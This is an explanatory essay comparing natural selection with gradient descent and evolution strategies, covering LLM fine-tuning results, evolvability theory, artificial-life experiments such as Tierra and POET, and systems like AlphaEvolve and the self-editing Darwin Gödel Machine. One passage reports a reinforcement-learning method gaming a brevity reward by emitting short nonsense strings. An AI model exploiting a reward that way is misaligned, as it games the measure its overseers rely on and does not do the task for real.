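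Luck in finding the algorithm would matter. Shulman and Bostrom think early neurons might contain a difficult piece of design that we have missed, because computer models of neurons predict their behaviour well but may be wrong in some subtle but important way. They also describe a kind of luck that we can't detect from evolutionary dates. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear takes over and is nearly always one that can't develop into a human-level brain. Planets with a good design would then have an ordinary-looking history, and their inhabitants couldn't tell how lucky they had been. Engineers could run into similar dead ends, though they can abandon a design more easily than a living population can.

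Something that was hard for evolution may be easy to program. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention a theory that human language depends on an operation called merge, which combines two items into a set that can itself be combined with something else. If merge required a particular combination of mutations that were useless separately, it might have taken extraordinary luck to evolve. Other researchers think language evolved gradually under selection. But a programmer can write merge in a line or two, so even if it took extraordinary luck to evolve, it wouldn't be hard to reproduce on a computer. The difficulty would remain if evolution had to find something that nobody knows how to program.

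### Correcting the estimate of computation

The crudest correction for luck multiplies the computation by the number of planets evolution would have needed to produce intelligence. If one planet in a million produces intelligence, 10⁴¹ FLOP becomes 10⁴⁷. Under SSA, the evidence sets no firm limit on how large this correction could be.

The correction is much smaller if we run one simulation for longer instead of running many. A simulation doesn't have to stop when the Sun gets too hot. As long as the chance of success is small, it grows in proportion to *t*ⁿ, where *t* is the time available and *n* is the number of hard steps. With ten hard steps, a run a hundred times as long is 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely to succeed. So even if only one planet in 10²⁰ produces intelligence, the correction might be a factor of about 100, which would raise Cotra's figure to 10⁴³ FLOP.

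That depends on the luck being spread evenly over ten steps. If all the luck was in a single step, the run has to be about 10²⁰ times as long, and simulating more planets would work just as well as a longer run. We can't tell from the dates which case we are in, because hard steps of very different difficulty leave the same record. But the correction should include only the steps the program has to repeat. For a simulation that starts with working neurons, an improbable origin of life adds nothing to the 10⁴¹.

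## How selection compares with gradient descent

Gradient descent extracts much more information from each trial than natural selection does from each life. Evolution strategies show the size of this difference best, because they use trial and error to adjust the same kinds of network that gradient descent trains with calculus.

### What random trials reveal

An evolution strategy makes randomly altered copies of a network and moves the network towards the alterations that scored well. Its estimate of the best direction is

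*ĝ* = (1/*nσ*) × [*F*(*θ* + *σε*₁)*ε*₁ + … + *F*(*θ* + *σε*ₙ)*ε*ₙ]

*θ* (theta) is the list of the network's *d* parameters. Each *ε* (epsilon) is a list of *d* random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and *σ* (sigma) is a small number that sets how far the copies differ from the original. *F* is the score, *n* is the number of copies, and *ĝ* is an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The method adds a small multiple of *ĝ* to *θ* and repeats. In practice it usually subtracts the average score first, so that the network moves towards copies that score above average and away from the others.

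If raising a particular parameter helps, the copies in which it happened to rise will score slightly better on average, so the sum will tend to raise it. But all the parameters change at once in every copy, and each copy's single score mixes their effects, so separating those effects takes more copies as the number of parameters grows.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, work this out for the simplest landscape, an even slope. The uphill part of the step has the same average length however many copies there are. The sideways part is √((*d* − 1)/*n*) times as long, and it shrinks as *n* grows because random sideways movements partly cancel. By Pythagoras's theorem, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore roughly

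√(*n* / (*n* + *d*))

The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. With 30 copies and a billion parameters, it is about 0.00017, or an angle of 89.99 degrees. If both methods take steps of the same length, selection climbs about 1/5,800 as far as gradient descent. Raising the cosine to 0.5 would take more than 300 million copies per step. Gradient descent calculates the gradient for the same examples with about as much computation as running the network three times.

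### Thirty copies of a language model

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune large language models, although these numbers suggest the method should be useless for models that large. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a particular task. The models had between half a billion and eight billion parameters, and each round used only 30 copies.

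The main task, Countdown, is to reach a target by doing arithmetic on a few given numbers. From 100, 50, 6 and 3, for instance, you can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared their results with PPO and GRPO, two standard ways of training language models by reinforcement learning. These are four of the seven models they tested:

| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Best result with reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
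|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Across all seven models, the evolution strategy added 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with 21.4 for the better version of GRPO and 17.9 for PPO. In most cases it also matched them with less than a fifth as many trial answers. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model but used the same evolution strategy settings for every model, so the tuning didn't give the evolution strategy an advantage.

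In another test, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for answering briefly. GRPO sometimes found that short strings of nonsense symbols earned a high reward, unless it was also penalized for straying from the original model. The evolution strategy didn't produce such nonsense, even without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that because the evolution strategy improves the average score of many similar networks, it gains little from a trick that works only at one precise setting of the parameters.

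The large lead on Countdown doesn't extend to every task. In *DART-ES*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The ordinary evolution strategy averaged 72.07 percent, GRPO 73.26 percent, and their improved version of the evolution strategy 73.53 percent. These scores are close, which is still remarkable for a method whose steps are almost at right angles to the gradient.

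### Why thirty can be enough

The formula for the cosine still holds for these models. Dailey and colleagues calculate that with seven billion parameters and 30 copies, the network moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as uphill. It still improves because the sideways movement does little damage, and only where the landscape curves downward. Adding copies reduces this damage, but once it is small enough, further copies make no difference. In their tests on small Sudoku puzzles, the gain per step levelled off at about 30 copies.

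Suppose that only 1,000 independent directions, an invented number, affected the score. Within those directions the cosine would be √(30/1,030), or about 0.17, about a thousand times better than the figure for a billion. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) had already found a similar pattern in pretrained models, which have a low intrinsic dimension, so adjusting a small number of combinations of parameters can work as well as adjusting all of them.

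Pretraining also seems to put good solutions near the model's parameters. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that networks that are better at a given task are very rare around the parameters of small models but common around those of large, well-pretrained ones. They are so common that changing the parameters at random many times, keeping the best few networks and combining their answers by vote does about as well as PPO, GRPO or evolution strategies. If random guessing works nearly as well as selection, the success of selection here mostly shows how much gradient descent had achieved during pretraining.

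Some researchers have needed about 30 random directions, while others have succeeded with one. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han traced much of this difference to how people rescale the scores. With only two copies of the model, the usual rescaling turns their scores into +1 and −1, however small the difference between them. When Cho and Han switched off the rescaling, two copies were enough to improve a capable model on GSM8K.

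Dailey and colleagues also found that, unlike most artificial evolution, these methods can keep improving a network when nearly all its altered copies score worse than it does. This happened partway through training. With billions of parameters, the random alterations all have almost exactly the same length, so they all lose about the same amount from the curvature of the landscape, and the remaining differences in score show which directions are better. A genetic algorithm that made changes of the same size and kept the best network unchanged would have stopped improving at that point. A small move towards the best copy alone also improved the network, but less than averaging all 30 copies did.

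Smaller alterations produced more copies that beat the original, but training went worse. The score varies erratically at small scales, so it is a poor guide to which tiny changes are good.

This sideways drift may do harm that the score doesn't measure. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned with evolution strategies lose earlier abilities. But in an earlier test on brief answers, Qiu and colleagues found that the evolution strategy changed the model's behaviour less than GRPO did for a similar reward. The two findings come from different tests and may both be right, but when a method drifts so far in directions nobody measures, the resulting models need testing on more than the task they were rewarded for.

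### A million copies at once

Larger populations were impractical for large networks because each copy needs its own set of random changes, and graphics processors are slow at running many different networks side by side. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) address this with a method called EGGROLL. Most of a network's parameters are in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an ordinary evolution strategy draws nearly 17 million random numbers per copy. In its simplest form, EGGROLL draws one number for each row and one for each column, 8,192 in all, and changes each parameter by the product of its row's and column's numbers. The processor can then run the original network once for all the copies and add a correction for each one that takes little computation.

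Each of these changes is very restricted, but the average of many isn't. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) calculates that on an even slope the restriction adds only 0.098 percent to the random error at a width of 4,096. For models with billions of parameters and large populations, EGGROLL is about a hundred times faster than an ordinary evolution strategy, and reaches 91 percent of the speed of running the model without training it.

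Sarkar and colleagues used it to train a small language model from scratch on one graphics processor, with up to 1,048,576 copies of the model. They report that Salimans and colleagues used at most 1,440 copies, but Qiu and colleagues put that figure at 10,000. Sarkar's model stored all its parameters as 8-bit whole numbers, so gradient descent couldn't have trained it in the usual way. It needed 3.40 bits to predict each byte of unseen text, compared with 3.58 for an ordinary transformer of the same depth and width trained by a plain form of gradient descent.

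This took about 180 times as many hours of computing as the gradient descent run. The better score is weak evidence about which method is stronger, because the two networks had different designs and developers normally use a more refined form of gradient descent than the one in the comparison. The population sizes are more informative. With only two copies, the model did much worse on the same data. If it has around five million parameters, as its dimensions suggest, a million copies give a cosine of about 0.4. A network with a billion parameters would need about 200 million copies to reach the same cosine. Network size matters a great deal when a search starts from random parameters, because the search gets no help from pretraining.

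In fine-tuning, EGGROLL did much better for the compute it used. With the same hardware and time, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35 percent on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23 percent with GRPO. EGGROLL also improved a 14-billion-parameter model from 13 to 30 percent on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, after 12 hours on 32 processors. Both models belong to the RWKV family, which needs unusually little memory for each text it generates, so EGGROLL could run 1,024 attempts at once in the Countdown test, compared with 64 for GRPO. With the more common transformer models, EGGROLL's results were about the same as GRPO's.

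### Where selection is the better tool

Gradient descent needs a derivative, and some systems don't have one. You can't change a whole number by a tiny amount to see how the error responds. A network that calls a calculator or a database has a similar problem, because the derivative can't be calculated through that call. An evolution strategy only has to run the whole system and score the result. Because it averages the score over random changes, it also has a slope to follow where the score itself jumps from "wrong" to "right".

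Discrete design choices pose the same difficulty for gradient descent, because a network can't gain a hundredth of a layer. Variation and selection can still compare a network of 12 layers with one of 13. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies them to the text of computer programs.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a score for whether two of a model's answers agree. The model answers a question in one prompt, and in a separate prompt it says whether it knows the answer. Ordinary training corrects each answer separately, so it can't directly reward agreement, but an evolution strategy can score the pair. A suitably designed reinforcement learning method could presumably do so too.

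Delayed reward is the most important case, because it is common in both nature and AI. A reinforcement learning method explores by making random choices at each step. If a model writes a thousand tokens and is then told only whether the final answer was right, that one piece of feedback has to cover a thousand random choices. An evolution strategy makes its random changes to the model's parameters once, before the model starts writing, so a longer answer adds no further randomness. Qiu and colleagues cite an analysis by Vemula and colleagues (2019), which found that the difficulty of exploring through parameters rises with the square of the number of parameters, while the difficulty of exploring through actions rises with the fourth power of the length of the task. Doubling the length therefore makes exploring through actions 16 times as hard and doesn't affect the difficulty of exploring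 through parameters.

Evolution strategies are also easy to spread over many machines. Each machine can recreate the others' changes from their random seeds, so the machines only have to exchange scores. Selection is still not a good substitute for a derivative when one is available, and in pretraining, the text-prediction loss has a derivative for every parameter.

### What a generation can learn

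A programmer can average the changes in 30 networks, which bacteria can't do with their genomes. If two bacteria each have a different useful mutation, their descendants compete, and one of the mutations may be lost. Sexual reproduction comes closer to averaging because a child can inherit both mutations.

The physicist David MacKay modeled selection in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In his model, a genome is a string of *G* bits, each with a good and a bad setting, and fitness is the number of bits in the good setting. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives.

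Suppose three quarters of the bits are already good and mutation is the only source of variety. If children have *k* mutations on average, they lose about *k*/2 good bits on net, because three mutations in four break a good bit and the fourth fixes a bad one. Their fitness also varies by about √*k*, and keeping the better half recovers roughly √*k* bits. The net gain, √*k* − *k*/2, is greatest when *k* is 1, at half a bit per generation. A longer genome doesn't help. Once more than five eighths of the bits are good, the gain is never more than about one bit per generation.

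With sex, each child takes every bit from one parent or the other at random. Children are on average as fit as the mean of their parents, and the shuffling produces far more variety. In a well-mixed population, fitness varies by about √(*Gp*(1 − *p*)), where *G* is the number of bits in the genome and *p* is the fraction that are good. For a genome of 100 million bits with three quarters of them good, that is about 4,300, and selection raises average fitness by a large part of that amount in every generation. Going from half the bits good to all of them takes roughly 100 million generations without sex but only about 25,000 with it.

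In MacKay's model, as in Dawkins's weasel program, each correct setting adds the same amount to fitness. Where genes work only in combination, shuffling them also breaks up good combinations. The population must also be large enough that good settings don't disappear by chance. The figure for sexual reproduction is therefore a best case. The limit of about one bit per generation seriously handicaps a population of asexual programs even on the easiest landscape.

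Selection can be roughly compared with gradient descent. By Patel's calculation, Llama 3 can store 0.07 bits per token of its training text. A training step for a large model often covers several million tokens, so this comes to a few hundred thousand bits per step. Parameters can store bits that do nothing useful, so the useful amount may be much lower. But a step takes seconds, while a generation of mammals takes months or years.

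### Rules and peaks that selection can't reach

MacKay measured how fast selection works on a problem it can solve. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which problems those are. In *Evolvability* (2009), he treats an organism as a rule that turns circumstances into responses and assumes that there is an ideal rule. Evolution then works as follows:

1. An organism's performance is how well its responses match the ideal ones, averaged over the circumstances it meets.
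2. Each generation contains a limited number of variants, and each variant has a limited number of experiences.
3. Selection chooses among variants that perform measurably better. If there are none, it chooses among those that do about as well as before.
4. A family of rules is evolvable if this process can get close to any rule in the family, from any starting point, in a feasible number of generations. "Feasible" means that the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

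Valiant proved that some simple families of rules are evolvable when all circumstances are equally likely, including rules of the form "respond only if all of these conditions hold". He also proved that anything evolvable is learnable from examples in feasible time, and that the reverse is false.

His example of something learnable that can't evolve is a parity rule, which says to respond when an odd number of certain conditions hold. Any two different parity rules agree in exactly half of all circumstances. An organism that attends to nine of the right ten conditions therefore does no better than one that responds at random, so selection can't favor it. With 50 possible conditions, there are about 10¹⁵ parity rules to try. A learner that sees individual cases with their correct answers can treat them as simultaneous equations and find the rule from little more than 50 cases. Selection can't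 do this because it acts only on the overall score.

Gradient descent fails on parity too. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah showed in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) that the gradient is almost the same whichever parity rule is correct, so it gives hardly any information about the correct one. Parity is therefore a poor example of an advantage for gradient descent over selection, since both methods need partly correct solutions to score better than wrong ones.

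*Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) examines how long a population takes to reach a peak in a fitness landscape. In smooth landscapes, where each mutation is either good or bad whatever the other genes are, a population can reach the peak in at most as many steps as there are genes. Some other landscapes also have only one peak, but whether a mutation helps can depend on the rest of the genome. These landscapes always have a short uphill route to the peak, but a population that always adopts the fittest available mutant may take a route whose length doubles every time the genome grows by a few genes, because the best immediate step may not be on the shortest path.

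Landscapes with many peaks can be harder still. When each gene's effect depends on at least two others, no process can find even a low local peak in feasible time in the worst cases, if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true. This holds for any mutation rate, population size or mating pattern, and for any algorithm an engineer might use on the same landscapes.

So a population can keep improving for as long as anyone observes it without reaching a fitness peak. Lenski's bacterial cultures, which were still gaining fitness after 50,000 generations in a constant environment, are consistent with this. Intelligence can still evolve without reaching a peak, because a brain only has to be good enough to be useful, and nothing suggests that the human brain is at a peak.

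### Whether human-like intelligence is too hard to learn

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024). They say they have proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

The argument concerns an engineer who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. She must find a program of limited length that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance. The proof that no feasible method can do this reliably relies on a puzzle that theorists already consider intractable. Someone gives you a source of examples and promises that either a short program predicts them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing.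 You have to say which. If the engineer had a feasible method, you could run it on the puzzle's examples and check whether the program it found beat guessing. That would solve the puzzle, so she can't have such a method.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the proof. The examples in the puzzle can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including patterns made by encryption, which are designed to be unlearnable. Human behaviour is more constrained. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people's sentences mostly follow a grammar, so a method could learn human behaviour well and still fail completely on the puzzle. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known for decades.

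Guerzhoy also points out that every step of the proof still holds if you replace "human behaviour" with "the labels on the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image dataset. Yet neural networks have been learning those labels since 2012. A similar substitution would prove that no program can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Human working memory is small, so Guerzhoy doubts that one could repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including the unlearnable ones. People who follow a complicated procedure usually write down the intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps has an easier task. He claims only that this proof doesn't rule out learning human-like intelligence, not that he has shown it can be learned. His objection is correct and is enough to refute the claim.

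He adds that every real learner has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a bias suited to images. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, states the theorem with a qualification, that learning a model of human cognition is intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models". A suitable inductive bias is such an assumption.

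Evolution produced human cognition by trial and error, but strictly speaking this does not refute a theorem about how the work grows as problems get larger. Natural selection did not work from examples of human behaviour, so it solved a different problem. A single success also cannot refute such a theorem, because an intractable family of problems can contain easy ones. Evolution might also have been extraordinarily lucky.

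The evolution of human cognition counts against the broader claim that creating human-like cognition is intractable by any means, unless it took enormous luck. Natural selection has no foresight, and MacKay's model suggests that its rate of learning was slow. Valiant showed that anything that can evolve, in his sense of the word, can also be learned from examples. If his model is a fair description of how human abilities evolved, those abilities can't be among the unlearnable patterns on which the intractability proof relies.

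Children are a closer match to the engineer in the theorem. A child can learn human-like behaviour from a limited number of examples in less than twenty years because the child's brain starts with an inductive bias that suits the task. The theorem doesn't establish how hard such a bias is to find.

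## Why artificial evolution stalls, and what language models change

MacKay's genomes and Valiant's organisms both face a fixed problem. Researchers have also tried to build worlds of self-copying programs that keep producing new problems, as life on Earth did. These worlds usually produce a burst of new forms early on and few after that.

### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray tried to produce something like the Cambrian explosion, when dozens of major animal groups appeared, rather than the origin of life. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one 80-instruction program that did nothing but copy itself. Its descendants took turns using the processor, and once they had filled about 80 percent of the memory, the system began killing programs to make room. Most mutations were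 copying errors. Programs could not write to one another's memory, but they could run one another's code, and most of what later evolved depended on this ability.

Parasites appeared within the first few million instructions. A single changed bit could make a program miscalculate its own length and pass on only its first 45 instructions. The offspring lacked the copying code, so they ran a neighbour's. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted these parasites, but then a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could overcome the resistance. Ray also found "hyper-parasites", whose code, when a parasite ran it, made the parasite's processor copy the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. In that population, a 61-instruction program spread that could copy itself only beside others of its kind. Cheaters of 27 instructions then settled between these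 cooperators and captured their processors.

Ray had designed none of this, and he called it open-ended evolution. His longest runs, of up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, cast doubt on that. When the system favored neither long nor short programs, the dominant programs stayed between 80 and 89 instructions long for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Within another million or two, they grew to between 400 and 800 instructions. After that, quiet periods alternated with chaotic ones, but Ray never saw these communities move on to much longer or shorter programs. Programs passed 23,000 instructions in one run that favored length, but a longer program doesn't necessarily do anything new, and nearly every invention Ray reported was another way for a program to get copied.

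### Measuring evolutionary activity

A world full of mutants always contains something new, so new genotypes alone don't show that adaptation is continuing. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, proposed a measure that depends on whether new things last. Every genotype gets a counter, which goes up by one for each time step in which the genotype exists. The total activity at time *t* is the sum of the counters of all the genotypes present:

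*A*(*t*) = *a*₁(*t*) + *a*₂(*t*) + … = *D*(*t*) × *Ā*(*t*)

*D* is the number of genotypes, and *Ā* is their average counter. If three genotypes have lasted 10, 4 and 1 steps, the total is 15 and the average is 5. A high mutation rate raises *D*, but it doesn't raise *A* much if the mutants soon disappear.

Genotypes can also last by luck. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) therefore paired each simulation with a neutral shadow, which had the same birth and mutation rates but chose at random which individuals reproduced. A genotype's usefulness therefore had no effect on how long it lasted in the shadow. The paper used the shadow to set a threshold, and counted a genotype as a new adaptation only once its counter reached a value that luck would rarely produce.

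They applied the same counters to families of organisms in the fossil record. Total activity kept rising because the number of families kept growing while their average activity levelled off. Total activity did not keep rising in any of the three artificial worlds they compared with the fossils: Evita, a simpler relative of Tierra; Bugs, in which simulated creatures look for food on a grid; and Echo, in which John Holland's agents fight, trade and mate.

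Two of these worlds limited how far adaptation could go. In Evita, the designers had blocked parasitism, so a program could gain an advantage only by copying itself faster. In Bugs, food lay in blocks of nine squares, and the best a creature could do was visit all nine in a loop. These creatures had about 10³¹ possible genotypes but hardly anything useful to do. Echo is a fairer test because its agents can adapt to one another.

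The comparison with fossils is also rough. A family of animals is a much larger unit than a genotype, younger rocks preserve more of what lived, and no finite record can show that growth is unlimited. The measure tracks lasting adaptation, not complexity, so a world could score well by accumulating thousands of kinds of simple parasite. The results are good evidence that these artificial worlds lacked something, but they don't show what.

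### Four explanations for the stall

The simplest explanation is too little computation. Ray's original program took 813 instructions to make each copy after its first, so his longest run had room for about 3.5 million such copies, whereas the worm-based estimate of evolution's computation allows 5 × 10³⁰ lives. One could test this explanation by running the same world with more memory and time and counting the new adaptations. If the count levels off at the same point however large the world is, computation wasn't the limit. Computation couldn't have been the limit in Bugs, because more of it wouldn't add a tenth square.

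Another explanation is that the environment doesn't become more complex. Ray admitted that Tierra's physical environment was simple, but he expected its inhabitants to become each other's environment, and he had some evidence for this. When he put 20 sizes of host together and switched mutation off, only eight remained after 30 million instructions. With a parasite added, 16 sizes, including the parasite, remained after 35 million. But all these ways of life revolved around copying code. Researchers can test this explanation by letting the challenges change along with the inhabitants while keeping everything else the same.

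The encoding, the way a genome specifies an organism, may also be too rigid. An agent in Echo always has a chromosome of eleven strings. Ray argued that Tierra's language, by contrast, could express any computation, but selection may have no practical way of reaching some of those programs. Longer programs also get more copying errors. At Ray's usual rates, a program of 80 instructions gets fewer than 0.1 errors per copy, and one of 1,000 gets between 0.4 and 1. Two of his communities died out soon after their programs reached roughly that length, probably because hardly any of the programs could still produce accurate copies. Changing the encoding while keeping the world the same would test whether the encoding causes evolution to stall.

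The fourth explanation is that artificial worlds never produce new levels of individual. Some evolutionary changes alter the units of evolution, as Rainey (2026) notes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. For example, cells that once reproduced independently became parts of animals, and selection could then act on whole bodies. Tierra's cooperators needed their neighbours, but each produced only its own offspring, and the group had none. To test this explanation, an experimenter could compare groups of programs that reproduce together with groups that are reshuffled every generation. If adaptation continued only in the groups that stayed together, the explanation would have much more support than it does now.

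### Evolving the obstacles too

In 2019 Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley built POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), a system that evolves obstacle courses together with the neural networks that steer simulated two-legged robots across them.

1. The system starts with nearly flat ground and one network.
2. It makes altered copies of its courses, for instance with wider gaps or higher stumps. It keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current networks, and prefers the ones least like earlier courses.
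3. An evolution strategy improves the network paired with each course.
4. From time to time, the system tries networks on each other's courses. If a newcomer does better, it replaces the network that was there.

Moving robots between courses mattered a great deal. On flat ground, one robot got stuck moving in a crouch. Its descendant had to learn to stand on a course with stumps, and when POET moved that descendant back to flat ground, it outperformed the original robot. The same evolution strategy usually failed when the researchers applied it directly to the hardest courses POET had produced and solved.

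POET encoded each course as a few numbers, such as the height of the stumps. A year later the team used small evolving networks to generate the terrain instead, and counted the courses that were both new and solved. The count levelled off with the original encoding but was still rising with the richer one when the run ended. This is fairly direct evidence that a rigid encoding can cause a stall. But even the richer encoding produces only ground to cross, so robots are rewarded only for learning to walk.

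### A language model as the source of variation

Ordinary computer code is a poor material for evolution because nearly every random change breaks it. Ray called ordinary programming languages brittle and invented a more tolerant one for Tierra. Large language models can instead propose changes to ordinary code that usually leave it able to run. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this idea to a method called Evolution through Large Models, which used a model trained on code in place of random mutation.

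AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known system of this kind. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, a person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a piece of code that scores any candidate. The system then repeats this cycle:

1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
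2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions.
3. A language model answers with an edit, which specifies the lines to remove and the lines to put in their place.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it. Easy tests can come first, so that hopeless candidates use little computing time.
5. The program goes into the database with its score. The database preserves different kinds of good program, so the search doesn't depend on the descendants of a single winner.

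AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for two-by-two grids which, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48, for complex numbers. Mathematicians already knew of methods that need fewer than 49, but those don't work recursively, meaning they can't multiply larger grids by treating blocks of numbers as single entries. Using 48 instead of 49 saves about 2 percent of the multiplications at each level of recursion.

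AlphaEvolve found the multiplication method indirectly, by using selection to improve a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent. It began with a standard version of the program. Over 15 mutations, it changed how the program started and took its steps, added random noise, and made the program favor whole and half numbers.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. Starting from simple or random constructions, it matched the best known answer on about 75 percent and improved on it in about 20 percent. Many of the matched answers may already be the best possible. But the team chose the problems, and each one needed an automatic score, so these rates don't measure how well the method would do on mathematics in general. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of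 nine benchmarks, which suggests that the approach doesn't depend on Google's own models.

Designing the evaluator can take a lot of human work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. Avida's researchers also had to supply intermediate rewards.

### What changes during a run

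A rising score could come from a new idea or from better settings for an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, on 16 problems in mathematics and programming. Each run had 100 steps. A language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types, and its labels mostly matched those of a person who checked 200 of them.

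The most common type of edit adjusted numerical settings. Structural changes were rarer but had about 1.55 times the odds of raising the score. Edits that brought in an outside software library, and so directly reused other people's work, had 3.58 times the odds, although there were only 104 of them and the labels for this type were unreliable.

The systems also repeated themselves. About 30 percent of the lines of code they added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and in 118 of the 121 runs this share grew over time. The systems keep a database of past programs, but it evidently doesn't prevent this repetition. The winning programs typically had only four to six edits in their ancestry, though a single edit by a language model can do far more than one random mutation.

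Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of runs on the mathematical problems and tuned only their numerical settings, using a standard method with 24 trials each. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program matched or beat the best result of the whole run. On one geometry problem, the full run reached 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886. Much of the later "evolution" in these runs was therefore numerical tuning, which a standard method does more efficiently. The earlier structural changes still came from the search, and AlphaEvolve's longer runs may behave differently.

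### Agents that edit their own code

While AlphaEvolve improves programs for other people to use, the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) improves a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and repair software. It is named after the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

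The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks some as parents, and each parent edits its own code to make a new agent. The system tests the new agents on programming tasks and archives those that still work, including many that are not the best so far. A later agent can therefore descend from a mediocre one.

In 2025 this raised the score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, from 20 to 50 percent, and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. It did worse when the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest agent, and also when they kept the agent that makes the edits fixed, so the archive and the self-editing each contributed. Evolution improved the agents' tools and working methods, such as how they view and edit files, but their ability to understand code came from a language model that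 was already trained and never changed.

The procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive was also fixed, and researchers have since worked on both this procedure and the one for editing. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of whole clades, each made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent can therefore get credit for being a good starting point even if it isn't good at the tasks itself. Natural selection can't choose an organism for what its descendants will achieve later. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share their experience. In Hyperagents, another 2026 system, agents can also edit the procedure that makes the edits, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that this brought gains in several domains. All of these systems still begin with a trained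 language model.

### Variation that isn't blind

In April 2026, the biologist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI*, a paper about where this could lead. They use the term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Unlike organisms, such systems could pass on traits acquired during use and improve by design, without waiting for a useful random mutation, according to a press release from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network.

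Darwin himself thought that organisms inherit some acquired traits, so the first difference is a departure from later biology. For example, a coding agent that writes a useful tool can give it to every copy of itself, much as Sutton expects owners to copy what one robot has learned into others. A system might also work out which function it lacks and copy the code from elsewhere. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria, which can pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated lineages.

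Designed changes also help a search leave low peaks in the fitness landscape. If an improvement requires five changes, each harmful without the others, a language model can write them in a single edit because it has seen programs in which they occur together. Its proposals are still guesses, and the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues examined spent most of their steps on dead-end branches. Selection is therefore still necessary, though the candidates are better.

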